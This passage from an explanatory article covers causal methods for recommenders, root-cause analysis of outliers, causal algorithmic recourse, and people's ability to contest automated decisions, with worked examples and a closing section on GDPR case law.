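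Xu and colleagues use the front-door adjustment, which can estimate an effect despite an unmeasured confounder if the whole effect passes through a measured variable. In their causal graph, an item affects a user's preference only through its fixed features, such as brand, colour or genre. With v for the item, m for its features, u for the user and y for the preference, the adjustment is

P(y | u, do(v)) = Σₘ P(m | v) Σᵥ′ P(y | u, v′, m) P(v′ | u).

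The method first finds the item's features, then estimates how users react to those features, averaging over the items in which users might have encountered them. Xu and colleagues report better recommendations than earlier methods on three real data sets. But the accuracy of the correction depends on the graph, which the researchers drew themselves. If viewers like a film for its soundtrack and the service records only genre and director, part of the film's effect does not pass through the measured features, and the estimate is wrong.

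### Evidence from interventions

Assigning items at random removes the need to reconstruct the confounder. If the service in the opening example asked 100 randomly chosen users to watch the horror film, about 20 would be fans, and the average rating would be close to 2.9. Tests like those in Yahoo! R3 and Coat can therefore measure how well a recommender predicts reactions to items that people did not choose. But they are expensive, and the results apply to the kinds of people who agree to take part. They also measure how people rate an item once they have tried it, not whether a recommendation leads them to try it.

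Only an experiment on recommendations can measure that second effect directly. Suppose a platform recommends a film to 10,000 randomly chosen users and withholds the recommendation from another 10,000. If 900 people in the first group watch the film and 600 in the second, the recommendation raised viewing by three percentage points. If it put nobody off, about two thirds of those 900 viewers would have watched anyway. These estimates also require that the groups don't influence each other, as they would if viewers told friends in the other group about the film.

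Outside researchers usually can't run such experiments, but they can create automated accounts and control what those accounts watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (PNAS, 2024). Some bots replayed the viewing histories of real users. Others began with the same histories, then followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

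The comparison separates the system's suggestions from users' own choices, which viewing records alone can't do. But a bot has no tastes that a video could change, and a fixed rule for choosing videos only roughly models how people click. The results are therefore strong evidence about what YouTube offered to accounts with particular histories at the time, but weaker evidence about how its recommendations affect viewers.

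## Causal models of a single decision

Experiments like the one with YouTube bots measure average effects, but someone who asks about a decision usually wants to know about a single case. If somebody supplies a causal graph and its equations, an analyst can trace an unusual claim back to the fact that made it unusual, or work out what else would change if the claimant changed something.

### Tracing an outlier to its source

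Suppose a childcare-benefit office records three facts about each family: the number of children (K), the weekly hours of care for all of them together (C) and the weekly amount claimed in euros (A). Its staff agree on the graph K → C → A and on two equations:

C = 20K + noise with standard deviation 5

A = 8C + noise with standard deviation 40

K has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. We can treat all three variables as Gaussian to keep the arithmetic simple. Two families each use 82 hours of care and claim 660 euros, but one has four children and the other has one.

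Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, begin by scoring how extreme a value is by itself. For unusually high values, the score is

S(x) = −log P(X ≥ x),

so a value that only one family in a thousand reaches scores about 6.9. Amounts average 8 × 20 × 1.5 = 240 euros, with a standard deviation of √(8² × (20² + 5²) + 40²), or about 170. A claim of 660 euros is therefore 2.5 standard deviations above average. About 0.67% of families would claim that much or more, which gives both families a score of 5.0. A detector that looked only at amounts would treat them alike.

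The next step is to compare each variable with what its direct causes would lead us to expect. The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Family with four children | Family with one child |
|---|---|---|
| Children, compared with the average of 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Hours, compared with 20 per child | 0.4 | 12.4 |
| Amount, compared with 8 euros per hour | 0.1 | 0.1 |

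The first family is unusual only in having four children. Its hours are normal for four children, and its amount is normal for those hours. The second family's amount is also normal for its hours, but it has 62 more hours than the equation predicts for one child.

Janzing and colleagues then divide the amount's score of 5.0 among the three variables, using Shapley values for the noise terms. They start with the probability that a family they know nothing about claims at least 660 euros, then fix the noise terms one at a time at their actual values. For the first family, fixing the number of children raises the probability from 0.67% to 36%, then fixing the noise in the hours raises it to 46%, and fixing the noise in the amount raises it to 100%. Each variable's share is the change in log-probability from fixing its noise term, averaged over all six orders. The shares are 4.4 for the children,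 0.4 for the hours and 0.2 for the amount.

For the second family, the shares are −24.9, 36.0 and −6.1, which also add up to 5.0. The share for the children is negative because having only one child makes such a large claim far less likely. The share for the amount is negative because the amount's own noise is too small to have produced the claim. These numbers are correct, but a claimant would probably find the table easier to follow.

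Treating the most extreme value as the root cause can pick the wrong variable, as an example from Janzing and colleagues shows. Let Y = X + N, where X and N are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If X is 2 and N is 1, then Y is 3. Y is about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean and X is 2, so Y is more extreme, yet most of its deviation came from X. They also prove that if X has an outlier score of at least c, the chance that Y scores at least c + 3 is no more than e⁻³, or about 5%. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) extends this to show that weak outliers cannot be responsible for strong ones. But the 5% limit holds whichever variable is the cause, so it can't replace the causal graph.

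Janzing and colleagues also analysed flow at stations on three English rivers and at a fourth station below the point where they meet. On 16 March 2019, the flow at the lower station was 9.58 standard deviations from its average, but only 2.39 from the value predicted from the upstream flows, so most of the excess had evidently come from upstream. Three days earlier, all four stations had high scores even after this comparison. The researchers suggest heavy rain, which was not in their graph, as an explanation. The true root causes for the rivers are unknown, but in simulations on 190 random graphs, where the researchers chose which variables to disturb, the comparison with direct causes found the disturbed variables more reliably than the ordinary scores did.

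### What only the graph adds

An anomaly detector can flag the one-child family without a graph if it uses all three columns together. One common measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is based on how far a record lies from the average after allowing for correlations. It is 6.4 for the family with four children and 154 for the family with one, because 82 hours of care and one child hardly ever occur together.

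But the detector can't determine whether the hours are too high or the number of children is too low. Suppose the staff had drawn the first arrow the other way, because they thought parents with plenty of childcare have more children. A model with this arrow can produce exactly the same records. In that model, the one-child family's hours are 2.5 standard deviations above average, and its number of children is 12.2 standard deviations below what those hours predict. The distance is still 154, but the root cause is now the number of children. The staff have to use their knowledge of families to choose between these two answers.

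Even with the right arrows, a difference of 12.4 standard deviations shows only that the equation does not fit this family. Janzing and colleagues describe such a score as grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that the assumed model holds in that particular case. The parents may have invented the hours, they may work nights, or the child may need care around the clock. A clerk may also have typed 1 instead of 4 for the number of children, in which case the hours are ordinary and the error is in a value that looked normal. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) extends the causal approach to separate such measurement errors from real changes in a mechanism, since earlier methods mainly identified where an anomaly began and not how it arose.

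A fault can also lie in the link between two variables. If the office's software applied an hourly rate of 33 euros instead of 8, a family with 20 hours of care would also appear to claim 660 euros. The original method would attribute this to noise in the amount. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) gives each arrow its own noise, so an analyst with a batch of such claims could attribute the problem to the rate. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slow Shapley calculation with a faster one. Both methods still need someone to supply the graph.

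*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) presents a method that does not need a known causal graph. If the equations are linear, and the disturbance is strong enough and spreads in the same way as normal variation, the method can identify a short list of possible root causes. The list contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes that they also affect through a feedback loop. The method has had encouraging results in areas including cloud computing. It is less suited to the one-child family if the family's circumstances have changed the equation itself.

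### Advice that follows the arrows

Causal graphs can also improve advice about recourse. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The bank lends if the salary plus five times the balance is at least $225,000. This applicant's total is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, so the bank refuses.

An ordinary counterfactual explanation changes the inputs directly. It would report that a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would have been enough. But suppose people who are saving for a home put aside 30% of their salary, so that the balance equals 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects it. The analyst can then calculate the effect of a pay rise in three steps:

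1. Find this applicant's U, which is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance, which becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the bank lends.

A $10,000 pay rise is enough because it also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the feature's range. By this measure, the pay rise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to savings directly.

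Advice that ignores such effects can also fail completely. In another of their examples, a farming team looks for a better place to grow rice, and the model indicates that a higher field would increase the yield. But higher fields are colder, which could cancel the benefit.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a risky customer, the ordinary method suggested waiting six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. For 50 such applicants, the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one decision model and 65% more with another. However, the researchers drew the causal graph themselves and fitted linear equations to it. They calculated the effects of the advice from those equations and did not observe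 anyone following it.

### When the equations are wrong

The loan advice depends on the arrow from salary to savings. If salary does not affect savings, and careful people just tend to earn more and save more, a pay rise will not add to this applicant's savings. The total will then be 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000, and the bank will refuse again. The advice also fails if the arrow is right but the effect is too weak. If the applicant saves only 20% of the rise, the total is 220,000. If the model instead leaves out a real arrow, the applicant would aim for a salary of $100,000 when $85,000 was enough.

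Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that no amount or type of data can remove this risk in general. An analyst needs the true structural equations to guarantee recourse, unless the person changes something that affects no other variable. Two models can predict the same result for every experiment but different outcomes for one person, as with the patients in a randomised trial.

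The paper's answer is to aim for a high probability of success. One method averages over many equations that fit the data, assuming Gaussian noise that is simply added to each variable. Another estimates the average effect among people who share the characteristics that the action leaves unchanged. The researchers tested both on simulated loan applications with seven variables. The table shows how often the advice worked with a linear decision model, and its average cost as a percentage of the features' ranges:

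| How the method obtained the effects | Advice worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| Fitted linear equations | 19% | 15.4% |
| Fitted nonlinear equations | 41% | 15.6% |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0% |
| Average effect among similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

Advice that asks for the smallest change usually moves an applicant only just past the threshold, so even a small error in the equations can make it fail. The methods in the last two rows add a safety margin, so their advice asks for larger changes. The low figure for linear equations also depends on the decision model. The same kind of advice worked for 80% of applicants with a neural network and 94% with a random forest. All the methods used the correct graph, so the test measured only the effects of errors in the equations.

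### Changing the score or changing the outcome

Advice can change a decision without changing what the decision is meant to assess. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer whose model uses car type to predict risk, because careful drivers tend to choose minivans. A customer could get a better score by buying a minivan, but would not become a more careful driver.

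The same researchers develop this distinction in a later paper. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, write Ŷ for the model's prediction and Y for the true outcome. An action that changes only Ŷ is gaming, and one that changes Y in the desired way is improvement. The causal method used for the loan looks for the cheapest action that leads to a favourable Ŷ. König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action a for which

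P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ,

where x is what the analyst knows about the person and γ is the required probability of success. This limits the advice to causes of Y.

Improvement also has to lead to acceptance, or the applicant gains little from it. Suppose the decision model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement, γ, and the model accepts anyone who scores above t. People it accepts score at most 1, and those it rejects score at most t. If η is the share it accepts, γ can't be more than η + (1 − η)t, and therefore

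η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of those who follow the advice will be accepted.

In one simulation, an employer predicted programming skill from causes such as a degree and from signs of skill such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The advice from both ordinary counterfactual explanations and the earlier causal method was only to change GitHub profiles, such as by adding entries. Hardly anyone who followed this advice became qualified. The advice from König and colleagues' method was to get a degree or gain experience, which takes more effort. This advice also nearly always remained valid when the employer used another model of similar accuracy trained on the same data, whereas the other methods' advice often did not.

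Advice can also invalidate itself when many people follow it and the institution retrains its model on the results. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no hidden common causes, this can happen for only two reasons. Either the advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or such an effect influences the decision or the advice.

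The second reason applies even to advice that really helps. In one of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants' autonomy, which the employer can't see, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the rest only the qualified are. The model accepts a group if at least half its members are qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

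Everyone rejected has an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they follow the advice to get a degree, only the 18% or so with an autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. Once people who followed the advice make up a fifth of the training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed advice.

This did not happen in the paper's experiments, where the acceptance rate for improvement-focused advice stayed the same after retraining. The rate for the other two kinds of advice fell by nearly 80% in a test based on college grades. König and colleagues had deliberately made the gameable feature easier to change, so the test shows how badly such advice can fail but not how often.

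Anomaly detectors pose a more basic problem, because their training data contain no outcome Y. The one-child family could lower its score by using less childcare, but if it really needed 82 hours, there would be nothing to improve. To give useful advice, the office would first have to decide which outcome it cares about, such as whether a claim is correct, and find out what affects that outcome.

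### Causal graphs of a black box's outputs

These methods all need a graph of the world. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, instead learn a graph of what affects a model's output. They describe each image by a few readable features, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and add the model's output as one more variable. They run the FCI algorithm, which resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes. The only causal knowledge they give it is that the output can't affect what is in the image.

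An arrow from a feature to the output means the feature is a cause of the output. A two-headed arrow means a hidden common cause links the feature and the output. FCI can also leave a mark when it can't rule out either possibility. The conclusions depend on faithfulness and, strictly, on unlimited data.

A simulation used images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles affected the response that a neural network had to predict, but circles also made rectangles more likely. The researchers left circles out of the list of features. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output and drew a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the output, which was evidence of a missing cause. A simple ranking by correlation could have presented rectangles as important.

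The researchers then examined two networks trained on real images and repeated the analysis on many resampled versions of the data. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups, the possible causes that appeared most consistently were wing shape and wing pattern. For one that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung and abnormal patches in the lung, all taken from radiologists' reports. These results seem reasonable, but the true graph was unknown, and the researchers say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. The X-ray analysis also used only 239 images.

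An auditor can use this method with only a system's outputs. An auditor who can also submit altered inputs can run a stronger, direct test. Sani and colleagues recount how Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. When somebody crudely lightened the skin in the picture, the label changed to "monocular". The learned graph describes the system's behaviour across many cases but doesn't explain why the system gave a particular person a certain score.

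People had chosen the readable features in all these tests. Sani and colleagues considered using unsupervised learning instead, but none of the available techniques was suitable. Some produced compact lists of numbers that might not correspond to anything a person could recognise or change. Another could make small edits that changed the model's output, but it did not identify which feature of the bird had changed. Sani and colleagues concluded that human judgement may be indispensable at this stage.

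### Who supplies the graph

Most of the methods for outliers and recourse take the graph as given. For the college grades, König and colleagues used a graph that other researchers had proposed. They acknowledge in their 2022 paper that such graphs are rarely available in practice and that hidden common causes are difficult to test for. Learning the graph from an institution's records is not yet a reliable alternative, since discovery methods did no better than plain correlation on the corporate filings.

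Recent work has not removed this dependence. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how people's responses to advice change their features and outcomes, and shows how to find stable policies when the model and the population affect each other. But it assumes a known structural causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) is about that uncertainty.

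An institution knows some arrows because it created them. The childcare office can be sure that hours affect the amount, since its own rules calculate the amount from the hours. It knows much less about why families need the hours they do. The equation of 20 hours per child may describe most families well but be wrong for parents who work nights or whose child is disabled. The finding about the one-child family depends on this less certain equation, so the office has reason to ask why the family needs 82 hours but can't infer the answer from the score.

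## What a person needs to contest a decision

A family that wants to contest a flag on its claim needs information to support its case. Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use to contest a decision, whether they want a reversal, a correction or a new review. They write "information" rather than "explanation" because some facts are useful even though they don't explain the result. For example, if the model's output had very low confidence, that is a reason to look at the case again. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of US public defenders, also lists an output's confidence level among the things that can help people and their representatives.

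Huang and Grote distinguish both contesting a decision and seeking recourse from justifying the use of a model. Justification concerns everyone the model might affect, and developers and institutions are responsible for showing that the model is reliable and fair. Recourse assumes that both sides cooperate, but a person contesting a decision usually has to find the error alone, and the institution may prefer that nobody finds it.

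Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Under a triggering standard, the person only has to show a serious possibility of error to start a review. Under an overturn standard, the evidence must be enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, so evidence too weak to reverse a decision can still start a review.

### Three faulty decisions

Huang and Grote ask how far counterfactual explanations would help in three cases. The first is the real case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and failed to get service jobs after scoring badly on a personality test. He needs the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview. But he also has to show that his disorder lowered the score and that it doesn't affect his work, and he can't learn either from the model. Behm had earlier job reports to support the second point, but another applicant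 with the same score might not.

In the second, invented case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual reveals the pattern that doesn't fit him, but this helps him only if he knows enough medicine to notice the mismatch.

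In the third, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough, and she knew that hers was 30%, she would spot the mistake. But the bank might tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which is also true but would not reveal the mistake. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

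Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and those that help with recourse rarely help with contesting. Recourse requires features that people can change, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features that they can't, such as race or sex. An institution could therefore choose explanations that are true but harmless to itself. Some features matter only in combination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten suspect yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of them, and each would need checking.

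Huang and Grote therefore propose that the affected person choose the questions. They would let people run the model a limited number of times on altered versions of their own record, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. Behm could then test the effects of his personality score and his race separately, and a case worker might suggest testing the score if he hadn't thought of it. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. Huang and Grote accept that the scheme would cost money and might help privileged applicants game the system, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

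### What makes a decision wrong

In their 2026 paper on contestability, Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision by the institution's own aims. Let Y be the property that the institution cares about but can't observe when it decides, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). They then define three decisions:

- The normatively correct decision matches the truth, so the bank lends exactly when Y = 1.
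- The epistemically correct decision is the one that the person's true features x support. The bank lends when P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ, where τ is a threshold that reflects how much risk it accepts.
- The actual decision uses a fitted model p̂ and the recorded features x̃, which may contain errors. The bank lends when p̂(x̃) > τ.

Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose probability of repayment is above 80%. If an applicant's features support a probability of 85% but the model estimates 75%, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. If another applicant's features support only 60%, refusing is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively incorrect if this person would have repaid. "Normative" here refers only to the bank's own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside whether those principles are fair.

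They distinguish four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the true Y | Evidence that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what the person's features support | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar case | Counterfactual explanations or anchors, combined with a sound rule of thumb |
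| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | LIME, combined with a sound rule of thumb |

An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output for similar cases. Only the top two levels concern the decision the person received.

### Why common explanations find errors only nearby

People judge an explanation by comparing it with rules of thumb, for example that very similar applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree for German credit data conflicted with such rules. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382, although asking for more money should hardly help. The researchers had deliberately let the tree overfit, and it was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in 70%.

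The conflict shows that one of the tree's two decisions is a mistake, but not which one. The refusal may have been correct and the approval of the larger loan wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use a model with one feature, x, between 0 and 1 to prove that this can happen even when the rule of thumb is sound. The true probability of repayment is x, and the bank lends above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise.

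An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused a loan, while one with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. If two such similar people should get the same decision, the approval is the mistake, because the second applicant has only a 26% chance of repaying. The first applicant has therefore found a real error in the model but has no claim to a loan. At x = 0.6, LIME would accurately show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance of repaying rises. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

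Under the triggering standard, such a conflict might still justify a review. But most models make errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a rule that accepted any nearby error would trigger a review for nearly everyone.

### Three stronger grounds

Models that fit the data equally well can give different decisions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random seed, and they all perform well. If 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 are wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove in general that a randomly drawn model's chance of being wrong about a person is at least the smaller of the two shares. This assumes that the person's data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the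 model it used.

They count such disagreement as a possible ground for reversal, which seems too strong for a 70 to 30 split. The bound applies to the choice of model and doesn't give the probability that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct answer, all 70 models that refused are right. The split is a good reason for a review, but people can't discover it unless the bank trains the other models and reports the result. Agreement among the models wouldn't prove the decision right either, since they could all make the same mistake.

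Wrong data give a person a more direct ground for contesting a decision. If Aisha proves what she really owes and the model approves her with the corrected figure, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To show this, she needs to see her record and rerun the model, the same limited access that Huang and Grote recommend.

The third ground is evidence that was not among the model's inputs. A student accused of cheating, for example, might produce early drafts and a version history. New evidence E is enough to reverse a decision if P(Y = 1 | X, E) and P(Y = 1 | X) fall on opposite sides of τ. Institutions seldom have enough data to calculate the first probability, so the person has to persuade someone that the evidence matters. Sometimes a decision is wrong but the person has no evidence to present, as when an applicant will repay a loan only because of a future lottery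 win.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this third ground with a theorem that extra evidence never makes optimal decisions normatively wrong more often. This is true when the threshold τ is one half, but it can fail for other thresholds. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and 91% of a certain group repay. New evidence splits the group into two halves, with repayment rates of 99% and 83%. The bank now refuses the second half, and its share of wrong decisions for the group rises from 9% to 42%. The bank still benefits from the evidence, because a 90% threshold treats a default as nine times as costly as losing a good customer. But most people in the second half would have repaid, and they were better off before the bank had the evidence.

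### Whether contesting requires causal knowledge

None of these three grounds refers to causes in the world. Aisha needs the correct figure and a second run of the model. That run identifies a cause of the output, but she can succeed without knowing anything about why people default on mortgages. Showing that models disagree doesn't require causal knowledge either.

In principle, new evidence needs only an association with the outcome. If the hospital had records of many vegans with thalassemia, it could count how many of them had chronic fatigue. It probably has very few, so Yaojun has to make up for the missing data with causal knowledge of how the disorder affects iron levels.

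Other complaints are themselves causal. Behm's complaint that the test is a proxy for his disorder involves the claims that the disorder lowered his score and that it doesn't impair his work. The housing-benefit claimant who uses a wheelchair claims that needing a lift led to the high rent. A medical certificate and a list of local flats with lifts could be enough to start a review, and neither person needs a complete causal graph. Freiesleben and colleagues mention the rule that only features causally relevant to Y should affect a decision, but leave it for future work.

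An institution may reply that causes don't matter as long as its predictions are accurate. Huang and Grote discuss critics who think a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than other decision-makers. Some of these critics would prefer independent institutions to check that models are safe, as in medicine. The institution's reply is strongest against complaints about proxies, because removing a proxy that predicts well may make the model less accurate. The objection then has to rest on fairness or law.

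The argument from accuracy is weaker against the other complaints. A model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one person in twenty, and Yaojun's diagnosis is evidence that it is wrong about him. A bank also can't defend refusing Aisha by pointing to the model's track record, because the fault was in her data. An institution that values accuracy therefore has reason to accept corrections and new evidence.

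### When the output is a cluster or an anomaly score

The argument from accuracy and the definitions of a wrong decision all depend on the true label Y, which an anomaly detector trained without labels lacks. Its flag has no true label to match and no probability P(Y = 1 | X = x) to compare with τ, so under those definitions it is neither correct nor incorrect, normatively or epistemically. The two lower levels of contestability also have no meaning here, because they refer to correct decisions and probabilities for similar cases.

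The claimant can still object to wrong data. If a clerk typed a rent of 1,400 euros instead of 900 and the corrected claim gets no flag, the office has not applied its own rule to the real claim. Disagreement between detectors becomes weaker evidence. If six out of ten equally good detectors flag a claim, the flag depends partly on chance, but we can't conclude that at least four detectors are wrong, because that would assume there is a correct answer. New evidence explaining a high rent may not help, because a rent of 1,400 euros is just as rare whatever the reason for it. If the office added a column for wheelchair use, the claimant's score might even rise, since few claimants use wheelchairs.

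"Wrong" has a meaning only when the office says what it uses the score to detect. If it is looking for misstated rents, the claimant can answer with a lease and bank statements. If it is looking for fraud, even a misstated rent isn't enough to show it, because the claimant may have made an honest mistake. If the office says that a flag means only "unusual", the flag is correct. The claimant can then dispute only whether being unusual is a good reason for an investigation, which in Huang and Grote's terms is a question about justifying the system.

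The office also has to find out how the score relates to the property it has chosen. Suppose it investigates some flagged claims and a random sample of all claims, and finds misstated rents in 6% of the flagged claims and 3% of the random sample. Flagged claims are twice as likely as claims overall to have a misstated rent, but 94% of flagged claimants have reported their rent correctly. That might justify a letter asking for the lease, but not stopping payments if the office's own rule required a probability above 50%.

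The same applies to clusters. A customer can check whether an insurer's algorithm assigned them to the nearest cluster centre. But when the insurer calls that cluster "high-risk", it makes a claim about future costs, which the customer can contest. Many scores go to an official who makes the final decision. Huang and Grote set this case aside, noting that the person would then also need to know how the official used the model's output.

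### Studies of people who contest

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Each read a fictional letter accusing them of an illegal holiday rental, along with information about a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had planned but not deployed. The explanation listed features with weights, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported the home was anonymous.

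All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of weights did not meet this need. One asked whether the city was saying they had rented illegally or only that there was a probability of it, and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. The participants who wanted to question the weights or how the model was developed were those with experience in AI fairness. Some participants began to question the system itself only when they imagined they had never rented out the home, because this would be hard to prove. Many wanted an independent third party to help them. The letter was fictional, so the study shows what people expect to need but doesn't test what would win an appeal.

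Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied real disputes over land and housing that didn't involve algorithms. They spoke to 29 people near Chennai in India, 20 of them applicants for land deeds, and to 15 people near Boston, including six applicants for housing assistance. Information alone was often not enough for people to act. Some were afraid of retaliation, some didn't have the time, and others didn't know which facts mattered legally. Lawyers, case managers and local coordinators helped people overcome these obstacles. One woman near Boston won her appeal with a case manager's help but still didn't understand why the housing authority had turned her down.

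Her case shows that a person can contest a decision successfully without understanding the explanation, as long as a helper does. The researchers found many participants through such helpers, so the study may underrepresent people who managed alone or gave up. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) similarly designed an interface for social counsellors who want to challenge a welfare fraud detection system.

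*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment on a related task, reporting illegal online content with advice from an AI system. Participants identified the relevant legal provision less accurately when the advice was wrong, but their accuracy fell less with "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional explanation of the advice. However, conventional explanations led to faster decisions when the advice was right, and evaluative AI did not reliably improve the reasons people wrote. The form of an explanation can therefore affect whether people notice an error, although these participants were not challenging decisions about themselves.

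None of these studies compared the success of appeals with and without an explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) looked at outcomes in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. Stewart proposes a right to test a system with modified inputs before going to court, much like the limited queries of Huang and Grote.

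The gap between 93% and 9% is weak evidence of how much such a right would help. Stewart warns that it almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and 17 of the 28 cases without evidence were still open. Stewart also coded all the cases alone. When it was unclear whether people had access to evidence, Stewart decided by whether they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims, and also more likely to win.

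## Court rulings, laws and reported cases

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

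Article 22 does not define what makes a decision wrong, and Radtke's *Right to explanation* treats the nature and requirements of the right to contest as open questions. Article 15 supports that right by entitling people to see their data and receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a dispute over a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what this phrase means.

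### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month, telling her that her credit standing was too low. The credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her by an automated process. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company appealed, arguing that the logic was a trade secret.

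In October 2019, a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but this did not let her understand how it had arrived at the score. The score also indicated very good credit, even though the operator had turned her down for bad credit.

The court's decision was final, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court listed what she should receive: the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. To let her check the explanation, the company should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before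 and after hers.

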